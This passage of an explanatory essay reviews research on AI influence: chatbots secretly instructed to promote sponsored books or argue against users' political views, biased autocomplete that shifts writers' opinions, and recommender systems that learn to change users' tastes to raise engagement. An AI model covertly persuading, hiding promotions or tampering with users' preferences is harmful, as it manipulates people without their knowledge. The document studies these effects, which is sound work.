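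Some of the assistant's persuasion came from how it presented the books. The models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They often attached caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence that gave no reason to read them. These two habits predicted a sponsored choice better than praise for the sponsored book did, but the models chose when to use them, so the link may not be causal. Describing four books dully and one well is an argument for that one, but it also changes how the options look.

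### What shoppers noticed

The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as favoured that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, so a score of 17.9% doesn't mean that 17.9% of people noticed. The next column gives the share who said they had noticed bias, which was 22.3% in the persuasion version. Of the books they named, 80% were sponsored, so the detection score is low mainly because most people reported no bias at all.

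On the search page, 11.7% of people reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, which is close to guessing. Search placement hardly changed what people chose, so there was little influence to notice, and these results don't show that placement is especially well hidden.

The figures for persuasion support a firmer conclusion, that at least 19 in 100 people changed their choice without reporting bias, even if everyone who did report it was among the 41 in 100 whose choice changed. These people knew they had received a recommendation. According to the argument that shaping escapes consent, knowing this gives people a chance to question the advice, but here it seldom made them suspicious.

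Concealment made the promotion even harder to notice, but also less effective. When the assistant had instructions to hide its intent, 14.6% of people reported bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate on the search page. People still chose sponsored books twice as often as expected by chance. To stay subtle, the models mostly stopped giving the other books dull descriptions, and they became about 20 points less persuasive. A company that pushes harder sells more but gets caught more often, so a company that expects complaints might prefer the concealed version.

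Labels did not clearly reduce the number of sponsored choices. In the labelled version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored". Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 points, but this difference could be due to chance. The uncertainty runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the label may have helped somewhat. Only 39.9% reported bias, but this probably understates how many people saw the labels, because the survey asked whether they had noticed "any bias" and a shopper may not regard an openly labelled promotion as biased.

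But people do overlook labels in chat. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a study in which 179 people each used one of three chatbots for everyday tasks. One had no advertisements, one worked them into its answers without disclosure, and one labelled them. For example, a request for a diet plan might produce a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. Half of the people who received labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. Many users preferred the answers with advertisements and found them friendlier, even though the advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many of the tasks.

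No version of the bookshop combined a label with neutral placement, so the results can't show whether a label works better on a list than in a conversation. Nor can they show whether a note about the provider's fee in the savings app would protect savers more beside the list of funds or inside the assistant's answer.

### What people did when they learned the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had created real interest in the books, not just pressured people into clicking. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again.

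The share of people keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion version. Most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up, so the drop was larger among those who had kept it. In the unlabelled persuasion version, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book, about one in six, switched to the dollar. Five people switched the other way. On the search page, 10 of about 133 gave up their book. These figures roughly indicate how many people would have objected to the influence if they had known about it, at least when objecting meant giving up only a cheap e-book.

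After the debriefing, people in the labelled version changed their minds about as often as those who had seen no labels. They had already had a warning, so the debriefing must have added something, perhaps the explanation that the assistant had described all the books in a way that served the promotion. A "Sponsored" label shows shoppers which book is promoted, but not that the assistant has deliberately undersold the other four.

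### Eight weeks of hints against one open argument

A person shopping for a book has already asked for a recommendation, but a company that wanted to change its users' political views would first have to bring up politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot to test how well this works. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, paid them to use the chatbot for four weeks so that they got used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

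For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against whatever view they already held on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when a user asked about jobs or taxes. Everyone else used an ordinary version. In the final survey, a chatbot openly argued against the views of a randomly chosen group of the ordinary version's users, about 510 of whom took part. The other participants chatted with it about autumn.

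The eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, that corresponds to a shift of 1 percentage point for the hints and 21 for the conversation.

The result is sometimes relevant to the dispute about shaping but doesn't settle it. Velez and colleagues compared covert directing with overt directing. In both cases a chatbot told people what to think about a policy, and no group received a changed ranking or default in place of an argument. The two treatments also differed greatly in how much they discussed basic income. Sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words in the covert conversations and 212 in the overt ones, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject.

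Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who received at least one covert argument because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered more openings to raise the subject went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as users with few openings, but their opinions moved no further.

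Secrecy alone doesn't seem to explain the weak effect either. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid the same pool of users to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had a hidden instruction to argue to some users that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the hints about basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable by nine weeks. The topic and comparison group were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a covert argument can work fairly well in a full conversation about the subject.

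People easily recognised the open argument as persuasion. They rated that chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade me" than others rated the chat about autumn. For the stealth version, the difference was 0.13. The open argument also moved people far more than the stealth version did, which fits poorly with the expectation that awareness protects people.

Users of the stealth version were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations on each question. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that might discourage companies from trying covert persuasion. The stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the message counts are weak evidence of whether dissatisfied customers would have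 left.

### How a news digest helped the hints along

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered basic income in a conversation. The researchers then changed the choice environment. On 9 September they put an economics story at the top of the chatbot's daily news digest, and a week later they added conversation starters on economic and financial topics to the home page. Everyone in the experiment got both features and could ignore them.

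By the end of the experiment, the share of the stealth group that had encountered the subject had almost doubled, to 60%. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. All the groups received the features at once, so this compares before and after, and other news could have contributed to the increase.

The digest and the conversation starters are examples of shaping. They steered people towards a subject without telling them what to think about it, and the opinion came from the chatbot's hidden instruction. The experiment shows how shaping can extend the reach of directing, though not whether the digest changed anyone's opinion by itself. The combination may be harder to spot than either part. Someone reading a transcript would see a user bring up the economy and a chatbot reply with a passing remark about basic income.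 To understand why the user brought up the economy, the reader would also need to know what was on the home page that morning.

### When stealth would have the larger total effect

An open conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of hints, but only people who are willing to have the conversation can be moved by it. Suppose a share *p* of a chatbot's users would agree to an open debate about basic income, while the others would decline and keep their views. The average effect across all users would then be

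0.36 × *p*

Stealth would have the larger average effect if this came to less than 0.034, that is, if

*p* < 0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.094

Among 1,000 users, stealth would therefore do better only if fewer than about 94 (roughly 9%) would have the open conversation.

Among other things, this calculation assumes that volunteers are no harder to persuade than people the researchers assigned to the debate. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged, and such people tend to have firmer views. If the volunteers' views moved only half as far, the break-even share would double to about 19%.

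The calculation also uses both effects as the researchers measured them, and they measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended. They cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how long either effect on views of basic income lasted. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a little over a third of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect shrank to a third here while a company kept the hints going, the break-even share would be about 28%.

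An ordinary company would probably get less than 0.034, because the researchers paid the stealth group to chat often, on a platform with features that encouraged talk about the economy. The researchers also chose basic income partly because it comes up easily and few people have fixed opinions about it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.069, which by itself would put the break-even share anywhere between zero and 19%.

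Nobody has measured how many people would volunteer for such a debate. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, not of people, so they can't be used directly in the formula. For any single policy, though, it seems quite possible that fewer than 9% of users would want a debate. Stealth would then have the larger total effect, though still a tiny one.

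### Autocomplete that takes a side

Autocomplete is a harder case because it influences people through sentences they may adopt as their own. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about policy questions, many of them with an AI tool that suggested how to continue. The suggestions favoured one side, and in a survey afterwards the writers' opinions had moved towards it.

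*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and could accept them by pressing Tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote unaided.

Opinions in the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. In the experiment on basic income, one open conversation moved people about as much, by 0.49 points. The topics, questions and participants differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to doubt that only open argument can move people this far.

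Most of the writers didn't realise that the autocomplete tool had influenced their thinking. Most rejected the idea, and a majority described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. An open political argument of similar strength was obvious to the people who heard it. If the comparison holds, autocomplete is about as persuasive as an open argument but, like a hint, often goes unnoticed.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that autocomplete influenced people more than reading the arguments as a fixed list did, so the content of the suggestions can't account for the whole effect. Writing alongside the tool seems to have added to it. However, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words, so seeing a suggestion while composing a sentence may be enough to change someone's opinion.

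### Whether autocomplete shapes or directs

An earlier experiment supports treating autocomplete as AI that shapes choices. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a tool whose suggestions favored one side. They call the resulting influence *latent persuasion* and compare it to a nudge, arguing that a biased writing tool makes some opinions easier to express, as a nudge makes some choices more convenient.

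To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session on screen, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When writers paused to think, a suggestion would appear, and they would start judging it before they had finished forming their own idea. Most asked only whether they agreed with it. One had intended to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong". In the session records, seeing suggestions on a topic made people more likely to write about it, even in the parts they wrote themselves.

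A writer who accepts a reasonable suggested sentence may never reach the different point she was about to make, much as a saver may stop at the first suitable fund in a ranked list. One interviewee described the suggestions as "more like a default". By the usual definition they aren't defaults, because a suggestion enters the text only if the writer accepts it. But accepting takes one keystroke, while composing a sentence takes thought, and differences in effort are part of any choice environment.

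Autocomplete can be called advice because its suggestions have content. The tool in the first 2026 experiment supplied arguments for standardised testing, which reordering a list could not do. But it never addressed the writer or told her what to believe, and only offered her something to say in her own voice. Mor Naaman, who worked on all these studies, made the same point in remarks published by AIhub: "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

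Autocomplete is probably best seen as a mixture of the two modes, because its words make an argument and its interface shapes how the writer encounters that argument. Comparing the effects of autocomplete and the fixed list gives only a rough idea of what the interface contributes, because the timing also differed. People read the list before they began writing but saw the suggestions while they wrote. A simpler test would show both groups the same sentences at the same moments, but let only one group insert them by pressing a key.

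The mixture matters for consent because the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed judged their freedom by the wrong feature. They felt in control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. They did control the text, but they had much less control over which ideas came to mind, and few seem to have considered that a tool could influence this.

### When a warning helps

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether telling people about the bias would reduce its influence, as it should if people are influenced because they don't notice it. The experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. They warned some participants before the writing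 task and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

Other experiments suggest that warnings can work. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried over three rounds of conversation to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, some with help from an AI that was wrong about one kind of image. In the second phase, people who had been warned misclassified 15% of those images, compared with 24% for those who had received AI help without a warning and 6% for those who had worked without the AI.

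A possible explanation is that a warning helps when people can work out what to correct. Someone classifying an image can ignore the AI and look at the cells again. Someone who hears that a chatbot leans left or right can discount arguments from that side. But a writer doesn't know what she would have written without the tool, so she can't tell which of her opinions to adjust, or by how much. Similarly, the shoppers who saw "Sponsored" labels didn't know how an impartial assistant would have described the other books. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

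It would also imply that disclosure should be as specific as possible. A note that "suggestions may be biased" gives a writer little to act on. A button that shows the strongest opposing argument would give her something to compare, and a table of fees would do the same for a saver. Williams-Ceci suggests a related change, putting the warning beside each suggestion as it appears.

### The comparison that is still missing

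Together, the experiments support the fear that directing moves people more than shaping does, though only for the forms of shaping that researchers have tested. A conversational argument moved people much further than a book's position in a list. That conclusion may not extend to every interface, because an autocomplete tool that never openly argued with anyone also had a large effect.

The evidence on visibility supports neither critics of shaping nor defenders of open influence. The critics would need to show that people overlook shaping more often than equally strong slanted advice, but the placement in the bookshop was too weak to test that. The defenders' case depends on people being able to resist an argument once they recognise it, and participants in the basic income experiment recognised the argument but were still influenced by it.

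A fair test would need shaping that influences people as strongly as the advice does. For example, Salvi and colleagues' concealed assistant led 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book. Researchers could preselect a sponsored book and adjust the effort of changing it until the same share of people ended up with one. They could then run both the preselection and the assistant with and without a specific disclosure, and ask people whether they had noticed the promotion, whose interest they thought it served, and whether they wanted to change their choice. If people noticed the preselection less often than the concealed advice, that would be direct evidence that shaping is harder to see.

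## What ranking and defaults do over weeks and years

In the bookshop experiment, moving a book to the top of a search page had no detectable effect on what people picked, but those shoppers made one choice in one sitting. A video app ranks hundreds of clips a day for the same person, possibly for years, and adjusts the ranking to what she watches. A pension default takes effect once, but a saver's money may stay in the default fund until she retires. An influence too weak to detect in one sitting could still matter over such periods if its effects add up, or if it changes what people want and what they see next.

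### How a recommender orders items

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the software behind a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. The app shows one full-screen clip at a time, so its ranking determines what a person sees next, whereas a shopper can scan a list and skip the top item. A typical user gets about 400 clips a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

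When she opens the app, the software narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates. It represents her tastes as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that it calculates from her past behaviour. It combines these numbers with features of each video and with the context, such as the time of day, to predict how long she would watch the video and whether she would like or share it. A weighted sum of the predictions gives each video a score, roughly

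Score = *a* × (chance of a like) + *b* × (chance of a share) + *c* × (expected minutes watched)

The 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores go to her phone. The platform sets the weights *a*, *b* and *c* to suit its business goals, and these weights can affect the ranking as much as the predictions do. Suppose a like counts for 1 point, a share for 3 and a minute of viewing for 2. A cookery clip with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a share and half a minute of expected viewing scores 1.13. A clip of a street argument with figures of 4%, 6% and 0.4 minutes scores 1.02, so the cookery clip comes first. The platform can put the argument first without anyone deciding that people should see more arguments. If it raises the weight on shares to 10, the cookery clip scores 1.20 and the argument scores 1.44.

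The social network X uses a similar method. It released new code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. By X's description, the feed mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from elsewhere, and a model predicts how likely the person is to react to each post in various ways. Each post's final score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, points out that any preference for certain kinds of content is now part of the trained model, whereas earlier versions of the code stated some preferences explicitly.

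### Calm posts and angry posts

A score of this kind predicts a person's reaction to one post at a time. Developers can also train a recommender on what happens over a longer period. They usually do this with *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries different actions and comes to favour those that lead to the highest total reward. The longer period gives the software a new way to increase that reward.

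Suppose an app shows a user 30 posts, one after another, and each can be calm or angry. She clicks on 40% of calm posts. Her chance of clicking on an angry post starts at 30% and rises by 2 percentage points each time she sees one, up to 60%.

A system that maximises the chance of the next click shows her a calm post, which she is 40% likely to click, instead of an angry one, which she is 30% likely to click. It does the same every time, because her interest in angry posts can't grow if she never sees one. Over 30 posts, she clicks 30 × 0.40 = 12 times on average.

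A system that maximises clicks over all 30 posts does better with anger. Her chance of clicking climbs from 30% on the first angry post to 60% on the sixteenth and stays there for the remaining 14, so the expected total is

(0.30 + 0.32 + … + 0.60) + 14 × 0.60 = 7.2 + 8.4 = 15.6 clicks

Showing only angry posts from the start gets at least as many clicks in total as any mixture of calm and angry posts, so the system does this even for a user who prefers calm ones. By the end, she clicks on angry posts more often than on calm ones. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting angrier users. The engineers chose a goal, more clicks per session, and the software found a sequence of posts that achieved it. The software needs only data on which sequences led to more clicks, not a concept of anger or preferences.

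The outcome depends on how far ahead the system is trained to look. Over 11 posts, both strategies yield 4.4 clicks, and over 12 or more, angry posts yield more. But even a system that looks only one post ahead can still end up choosing angry posts. If a news event or a paid promotion puts six of them in front of her, her chance of clicking on the next one will be 42%, and a system that has kept its estimates up to date will then choose anger too.

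Her clicks can't show whether the change was good for her. At her original click rate, 30 angry posts would have drawn only 9 clicks, compared with 12 for calm ones. At her final rate, the same angry posts would draw 18. A company that judges its feed by her current behaviour will conclude that the feed has served her well.

### Simulated users, 2020 to 2022

Researchers worked out the theory of this problem before they had much evidence from real platforms. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions, but also by making its users more predictable. It can do this by changing their interests or driving away the ones who are hard to predict. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory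 articles may lose its moderate readers and find the rest easier to please.

"Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for any change in a system's data that the system itself causes. It can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and a change in the training method can reveal it. In one of their tests, a program had to predict two numbers, and a bad guess at one made the other easier to predict later. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this. The researchers then added a method that trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs trained this way often learned to make the bad guesses, although the measure of success hadn't changed. In a simulated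 news service, the same method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did.

Ordinary product testing could have a similar effect. Suppose each version of a company's recommender optimises only for the next click, but the company tries ten versions for a month each and keeps the one with the highest usage. This favours whatever raises usage over a month, including changes in the users.

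*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a long-horizon system with a short-sighted one in simulation. The long-horizon system achieved an engagement score of 7.49 and the short-sighted one 5.71. When the researchers rescored the chosen items using people's initial tastes, the scores fell to −0.08 and 1.99 respectively. Both systems had changed people's tastes, but the long-horizon system had changed them so much that people's choices had no value by their original tastes.

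Carroll and colleagues also trained a system with a penalty for moving users' tastes away from where they began and from where they would have drifted if users had seen random items. Its engagement score was lower, at 5.28, but it scored 6.21 when judged by users' original tastes. A company could therefore avoid most of the shift by giving up some engagement, if it could estimate what its users' tastes would otherwise have been.

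A system can also change people by showing them things they dislike. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that recommended 30 articles to each user, choosing from left-wing, centrist and right-wing ones. They assumed, based on some earlier research, that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. The trained system first tested left-wing users' reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. Once they had become more partisan, it got more clicks by showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and only the centrist user was not treated this way.

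Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting *user tampering* if it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect later preferences. The calm-and-angry system meets this definition because it would show calm posts if the user's interest in angry ones stayed at 30%.

The simulations in all three papers include users who can be changed, so they show that the incentive can exist and that common training methods can find it, but not how often this happens on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured its extent.

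Krueger and colleagues note that the same problem can arise beyond feeds, whenever developers train a system on human feedback, since one way to get better feedback is to make people easier to satisfy. Developers train chat assistants partly on such feedback, so an assistant could in principle change its users' standards through what it tells them.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Luo and colleagues report an experiment on a Chinese video platform. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short, friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the software gave these clips a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once they had been shown one clip. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the standard ranking.

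The campaign used both modes of influence. The clips gave open advice, and the bonus changed the ranking to deliver it. Late-night use rose 14.75% and total use rose 2.18%. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign. In the eighth week, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the comparison group.

Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed interests that the recommender had missed. If it had rarely shown a user celebrity videos, it had little data on whether she would like them, and so no reason to show her more. Her reaction to the clip supplied that data. The feeds of users in the campaign group changed and stayed different after the bonus ended. Over the following eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of their recommendations than in the comparison group, sport a 1.3% larger share, and books a 2.4% smaller share. The categories that gained were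 generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content.

On this account, the system discovered tastes people already had rather than creating new ones. That is plausible, but the two are hard to tell apart from viewing records. Someone who had always liked celebrity clips and someone who grew to like them after seeing a few would leave much the same data. Similarly, an engineer looking at the six stray angry posts in the earlier example would see only that the user was more interested in anger than the system had estimated.

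The size of the effect calls for some caution. The campaign changed at most one recommendation per user, and only 18.5% of the campaign group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the comparison group. Among the extra people it reached, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%. Luo and colleagues describe the effects as unusually large for such a small change, and it would help if another platform repeated the experiment. The result did pass one good check, since the campaign made no difference to people who never opened the app at night.

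If the result holds up, it shows that a recommender can prolong an effect opposite to the one its operators wanted. The platform told users to go to bed, but its recommender responded to their reactions with recommendations that further encouraged them to stay up.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A feed might affect habits, such as late-night viewing, more easily than opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured opinions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X's users could choose between a "Following" feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed in chronological order, and a "For you" feed, where an algorithm reordered those posts and added others. Working independently of X, the researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

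Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used X's default, the algorithmic feed, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had been avoiding it and switching it off for people who were used to it. The table shows the change in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on their original feed.

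| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of those from switching it off are. The sizes are uncertain because only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed. The true shift in views of Zelensky, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards each party. The shifts in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

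The algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations across all the policy and news questions combined. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hints about basic income moved opinions less than that, and a single open conversation moved them about three times as much. The comparison is rough because the subjects and questions differed.

The algorithm worked partly by changing whose arguments people saw. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%) and posts from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%), and a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%). Readers could see the opinion each author openly expressed, but they could not detect X's selection from any single post.

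### Why switching it off changed so little

Switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference largely to the accounts that people follow. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too, because that feed shows whatever a person follows. After seven weeks with the algorithm, a user's chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than if she had never switched it on. People who switched the algorithm off hardly changed the mix of accounts they followed.

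This explanation is convincing but incomplete. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again during the study, so the persistence is an inference from two different groups. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, for instance. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups could differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

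The findings may also not hold over longer periods or in other settings. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), journalism professor Ramón Salaverría points out that seven weeks can't reveal the effects of years of use. Data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the political shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, which happened to favour conservative posts on X at the time. In another country or period, the same ranking method might favour the left.

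The role of followed accounts may also explain a well-known result from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Switching off the algorithm on X had no effect either. The Facebook and Instagram result leaves open whether feed algorithms affect politics, because the experiment only switched the algorithms off, for people who might have spent years following accounts and joining groups that the algorithms had suggested.

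Other explanations are possible. The chronological feeds showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which may have offset some benefit of leaving the algorithm. Opinions may also be unusually firm during a presidential campaign. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that people saw a lot of content from sources that shared their politics, without becoming more polarised as a result. A better test would give the algorithm to people who had never used it, which is difficult on platforms where nearly everyone starts with it.

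### Moving hostile posts up or down

An algorithm changes many things in a feed at once, and some of its effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only people's exposure to posts expressing hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic rules. They built a browser extension that used a language model to find these posts and re-ranked people's X feeds as they loaded. After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week pushing the posts far down the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants and adding extra ones to the feeds of others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

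People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler. Both changes are small, and their margins of error almost reach zero, but Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each equals about three years of the long-term change in how Americans feel about the other party. Nobody checked whether the effects outlasted the study. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in those emotions.

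Afterwards, 74.2% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. That figure includes the control groups, whose feeds hadn't changed, so it overstates how well the re-ranking was hidden. But those who did report a change guessed wrongly about what it was, even though they had all knowingly installed the software. Unlike the bookshop placement, this ranking had an effect, and people seem to have had little idea what it was doing.

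The experiment gives less support to the calm-and-angry example. Hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, and seeing more of them didn't significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they shared things. A week may be too short for people to develop an appetite for anger, or perhaps most people don't develop one.

Reviewing the wider research, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that even large experiments have reached opposite conclusions about how recommenders affect people. Field studies tend to be short, and simulations can cover long periods but depend on their assumptions. The evidence on preference shifts has the same limits. Simulations show how a system could benefit from changing its users, and field experiments show that feeds do change some habits and opinions, but nobody has yet shown that a deployed system changes tastes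 because the change would benefit it later.

### How strong nudges are

Researchers have studied defaults and other nudges for much longer than feeds. The best-known result is Madrian and Shea's finding that automatic enrolment sharply raised pension participation. Many of the workers enrolled this way also kept the default contribution rate and fund, which few colleagues had picked when they had to choose for themselves.

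Researchers disagree about how well nudges other than pension defaults work. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled over 440 results from more than 200 studies, in what *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* describes as the most comprehensive review so far. They concluded that choice architecture works in many settings, but also found moderate *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to print successes and leave out failures.

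Publication bias can make a useless nudge look effective. Suppose 40 teams test a nudge that does nothing. On average, one team will find a significant improvement by chance. If journals print only that team's study, anyone who reviews the published results will find a benefit that doesn't exist. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data that Mertens and colleagues had collected and found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for missing studies.

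That conclusion is about an average across very different interventions, so it doesn't mean that every nudge fails. A default that enrols someone in a pension and a poster that encourages her to take the stairs are both called nudges, but they have little else in common. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) think it more useful to ask under what conditions a nudge works.

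Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos largely avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the complete records of two organisations that run nudge trials in the United States. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports their results. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges increased the take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 17.5% to 18.9%. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication and to academic studies too small to give reliable results. The 1.4-point figure is probably the best guide to what a typical nudge achieves when a government uses it on a large scale.

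Defaults seem to be stronger than most nudges. A 2023 review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimates an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations for defaults, 0.67 for making an option less convenient, and 0.27 for highlighting information. But the estimate for defaults comes from only 14 results, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00. Publication bias may have inflated it too. A more recent review of messages about what other people do, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, also found suspiciously many positive results among its least precise studies.

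These averages may be a poor guide to how strongly AI can shape choices. A government trial usually tests one or two versions of a letter that somebody thought would work. The savings app's software could test hundreds of screens on its users and keep the most effective one. The provider would probably overestimate the winning screen's effect because some of its success would be luck, much as published results overstate the effects of nudges. With enough users, the provider could correct for this by retesting the winner, and would still end up with a screen that is more effective than average.

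### Whether shaping is weak and easy to resist

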